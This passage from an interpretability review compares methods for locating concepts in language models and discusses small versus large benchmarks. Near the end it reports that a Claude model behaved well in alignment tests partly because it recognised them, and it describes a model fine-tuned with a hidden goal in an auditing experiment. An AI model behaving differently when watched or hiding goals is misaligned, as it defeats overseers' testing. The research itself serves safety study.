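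| Whole activation | 68 (100) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |

The last column uses RAVEL's table of real cities. Learned directions did best, as Mueller and colleagues expected, because only that method learns its directions from the target variable. SAE latents did no better than neurons, consistent with SAEs' weak results in AxBench.

Principal components did poorly on the colour questions, but this failure did not carry over to the easy science questions. On the colour questions, they were much worse than neurons at locating the answer, averaging 57 against 84 on Gemma and 65 against 86 on Llama. On the science questions, the gap was much smaller, at 78 against 82 on Gemma and 84 against 85 on Llama. Mueller and colleagues suspect that about 100 colour questions were too few to compute good principal components. A researcher who tested the method only on the colour questions, the simpler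 task, would have underestimated it.

Entrants to the 2025 BlackboxNLP contest, which used MIB's tracks, improved on these results. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, methods that used non-linear functions in training were substantially better at finding variables. These methods still need to be tested on an untrained network, because a non-linear map can succeed there too.

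### From chess and Othello to language

Researchers have also carried a training method from a small benchmark to a large one. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) tests SAEs on networks that are more realistic than toy data but still have features people can list in advance. The networks are two eight-layer transformers with 512-dimensional activations, one trained on 20 million randomly generated Othello games and the other on 16 million chess games between people. Although neither model was given the rules or a picture of the board, the chess model chose a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes could recover the board position from both models.

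In chess, the board position provides 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 labels, which are statements such as "there is a white knight on f3" that are true or false at every move. Karvonen and colleagues used them for two scores. Coverage is the best F1 score any single latent achieves in detecting a statement, averaged over all statements. Board reconstruction tests whether the latents that are right at least 95% of the time when they fire are together enough to rebuild positions from games that were not used to choose them.

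Their new training method, p-annealing, changes the penalty that keeps most latents inactive. Instead of the latents' activities, it adds up their p-th powers:

λ(z₁ᵖ + z₂ᵖ + …)

Suppose an SAE can represent something with one latent at strength 4 or with four latents each at strength 1. When p is 1, the penalty is 4λ either way. When p is 0.2, the penalty is about 1.3λ for the single latent and still 4λ for the four latents, so training favours the single latent. Starting with a low p made training more likely to get stuck in a poor solution, so p starts at 1 and falls gradually to 0.2.

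On the board games, p-annealing did better than the standard method on the usual scores for reconstruction and sparsity and on the two new scores based on the board. It did about as well as Gated SAEs, which need more computation.

The next year, Karvonen and colleagues included p-annealing among SAEBench's seven designs and trained it on two ordinary language models. Matryoshka SAEs beat p-annealing and the other designs on five of the eight measures at typical sparsity levels. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the board-game study compared only standard and Gated SAEs, each with and without p-annealing. It could not show how the method would rank against later designs such as Matryoshka.

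The board games may also have lacked the kind of concept that gives Matryoshka SAEs their advantage. These SAEs do well with broad concepts that contain narrower ones, as "dog" contains "golden retriever". In the list of board positions, a statement such as "white knight on f3" is not a special case of any other, so a test built from that list might not have favoured Matryoshka SAEs even if the researchers had included them.

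SAEBench's SAEs have since become a standard collection for testing new measures. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses 252 of them, covering all seven designs, three dictionary sizes, two language models and six levels of sparsity.

### An earlier case from image research

Image researchers had a similar problem in the late 2010s. They wanted networks to learn, without labels, "disentangled" representations in which one number would stand for an object's size, another for its position, and so on. They usually tested their methods on small image datasets in which these factors were known.

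Locatello and colleagues (2019) trained more than 12,000 models on seven such datasets for *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. The random seed and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels, even by reusing settings that had worked on another dataset.

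They also proved that learning such representations without labels is impossible in general unless one makes assumptions about the data and the models. A simple case shows why. Suppose two independent factors, a and b, follow bell curves of the same width. Then

(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2

are also independent and follow the same bell curves. A network that had learned these mixtures could describe the images just as well as one that had learned a and b, so nothing in the images would reveal which pair was the "real" one.

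SAEs avoid this case by assuming that each feature is usually inactive. If a and b are both rare, each mixture is active about twice as often as a or b, so a penalty on activity favours the original pair. But the practical lesson still applies. Developers of SAEs long chose designs by reconstruction and sparsity, which need no labels, and an SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions. Researchers exposed the problem for images using small datasets with known factors, but they could not use the results on one dataset to choose settings for the next.

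### What small benchmarks usually leave out

A short list of separate concepts in plain questions omits much of what makes ordinary language difficult. Researchers have added most of the missing features in one benchmark or another, with very different effects:

| Often missing | Example of a test that includes it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts that occur together | RAVEL's attributes of real cities, as used in MIB | Learned directions averaged 75% for continents, but only 57% to 58% for countries |
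| Concepts within broader concepts | SynthSAEBench's trees and SAEBench's absorption test | Matryoshka SAEs did best on recovery and absorption |
| Words with several meanings | AxBench's hard negatives | Little effect on the overall score, because there are so few |
| Indirect phrasing | Abdelwahab and colleagues' texts without obvious word stems | Word vectors alone still predicted ambition 87% of the time |
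| Several concepts at once | AlignSAE's questions with two relations | The best swap success was about 8%, compared with about 85% for single relations |
| Use in a later step | MIB's carried one | At chance on Gemma and only slightly better on Llama |

The 57% to 58% score for countries is weaker than it looks, because a method that did nothing would score about 50% on MIB's version of RAVEL too.

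The result for the carried one is the hardest to interpret. Llama answers 96% of the additions correctly, so it has some way of computing the tens digit. But Mueller and colleagues point out that it may not use a carried one at all, or may represent it in a form that linear methods can't find. They looked for it only at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number, so it could also be elsewhere. A failure on an InterpBench network trained to carry the one would clearly be the method's fault, but a failure on Llama could mean that there was no carried one to find.

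These additions show that success on single, clearly worded concepts is weak evidence for success on harder ones. AlignSAE's swap success dropped even though the model stayed the same size, so problems that people might blame on scale can appear on GPT-2 once the questions become more complicated. Adding such questions to a small benchmark also takes far fewer resources than moving the experiment to a larger model.

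### Judging methods by practical tasks

Some researchers would avoid the question of transfer by testing methods on large models from the start. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (30 November 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aims to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now judges its work by "proxy tasks", which are measurable tasks on current models that should track progress towards a safety goal. The team considers a proxy task good if succeeding at it would make researchers believe they were closer to the real goal.

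Their main example comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). The model appeared to misbehave in 0% of the existing alignment tests, but it had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers found a direction associated with this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, the model appeared to misbehave in about 8% of the tests. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the statement appeared, Nanda (2025) also used this case to argue for practical tests. Simple steering had worked better than more complex methods, including SAEs.

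The team's other example is their own work on SAEs, which occupied them for much of 2024. They now think they would have learned faster from proxy tasks than from measuring reconstruction and sparsity. They could not say what a somewhat smaller reconstruction error meant for anyone using an SAE. Practical tests gave clearer results. For instance, they showed that the team had been mostly wrong to expect classifiers built on a few SAE latents to perform better on unfamiliar data. The team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

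*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is sceptical of toy models and of tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, because researchers may end up studying oddities that do not occur in the most advanced models. It accepts that such work can be excellent, but asks for a stronger explanation of how it serves the real goal. The agreement between GPT-2 and Llama in MIB is some evidence against dismissing small models, but it concerns one template task, and Llama-3.1 8B is itself far from the most advanced models.

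The strongest objection to relying on practical tasks is that a failure does not show which step went wrong. Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on a large model, selects a latent that seems to represent deception, and uses it to detect lies. The detector misses most of them. Any of these explanations would fit:

- The SAE did not learn the model's feature for deception.
- It learned the feature, but the researcher chose the wrong latent.
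- The model represents deception in several different ways, or in a way that no single direction can capture.
- Many of the texts labelled as lies were honest mistakes.

Small benchmarks can separate some of these explanations. A researcher who knows the features can check whether the SAE learned the right direction and whether the selection procedure picks it. Using invented facts makes the labels certain. If every step works on the benchmark, the researcher can look at what the large model has that the benchmark lacks. Without such tests, the researcher might spend months improving the SAE when the labels were wrong.

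A success on a practical task is easier to defend, because a detector that catches lies is useful whatever its latents represent. But the task may still be a poor proxy for the real goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, considers this the main risk of the pragmatic approach, since a proxy task tends to diverge from the real goal as researchers optimise for it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that in practice researchers end up pursuing better scores instead of trying to understand the model.

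DeepMind's team replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one experiment they cite, organisers fine-tuned a language model to have a hidden goal, and investigators who did not know the goal tried to discover it. The organisers knew the right answer, as in a small benchmark, but the investigators had to find it in a full language model among everything else it had learned. The experiment could test whether the investigators' methods led them to the goal, but not whether they had found the directions that encode it, because the organisers had trained the goal into the model and did not know those directions either.
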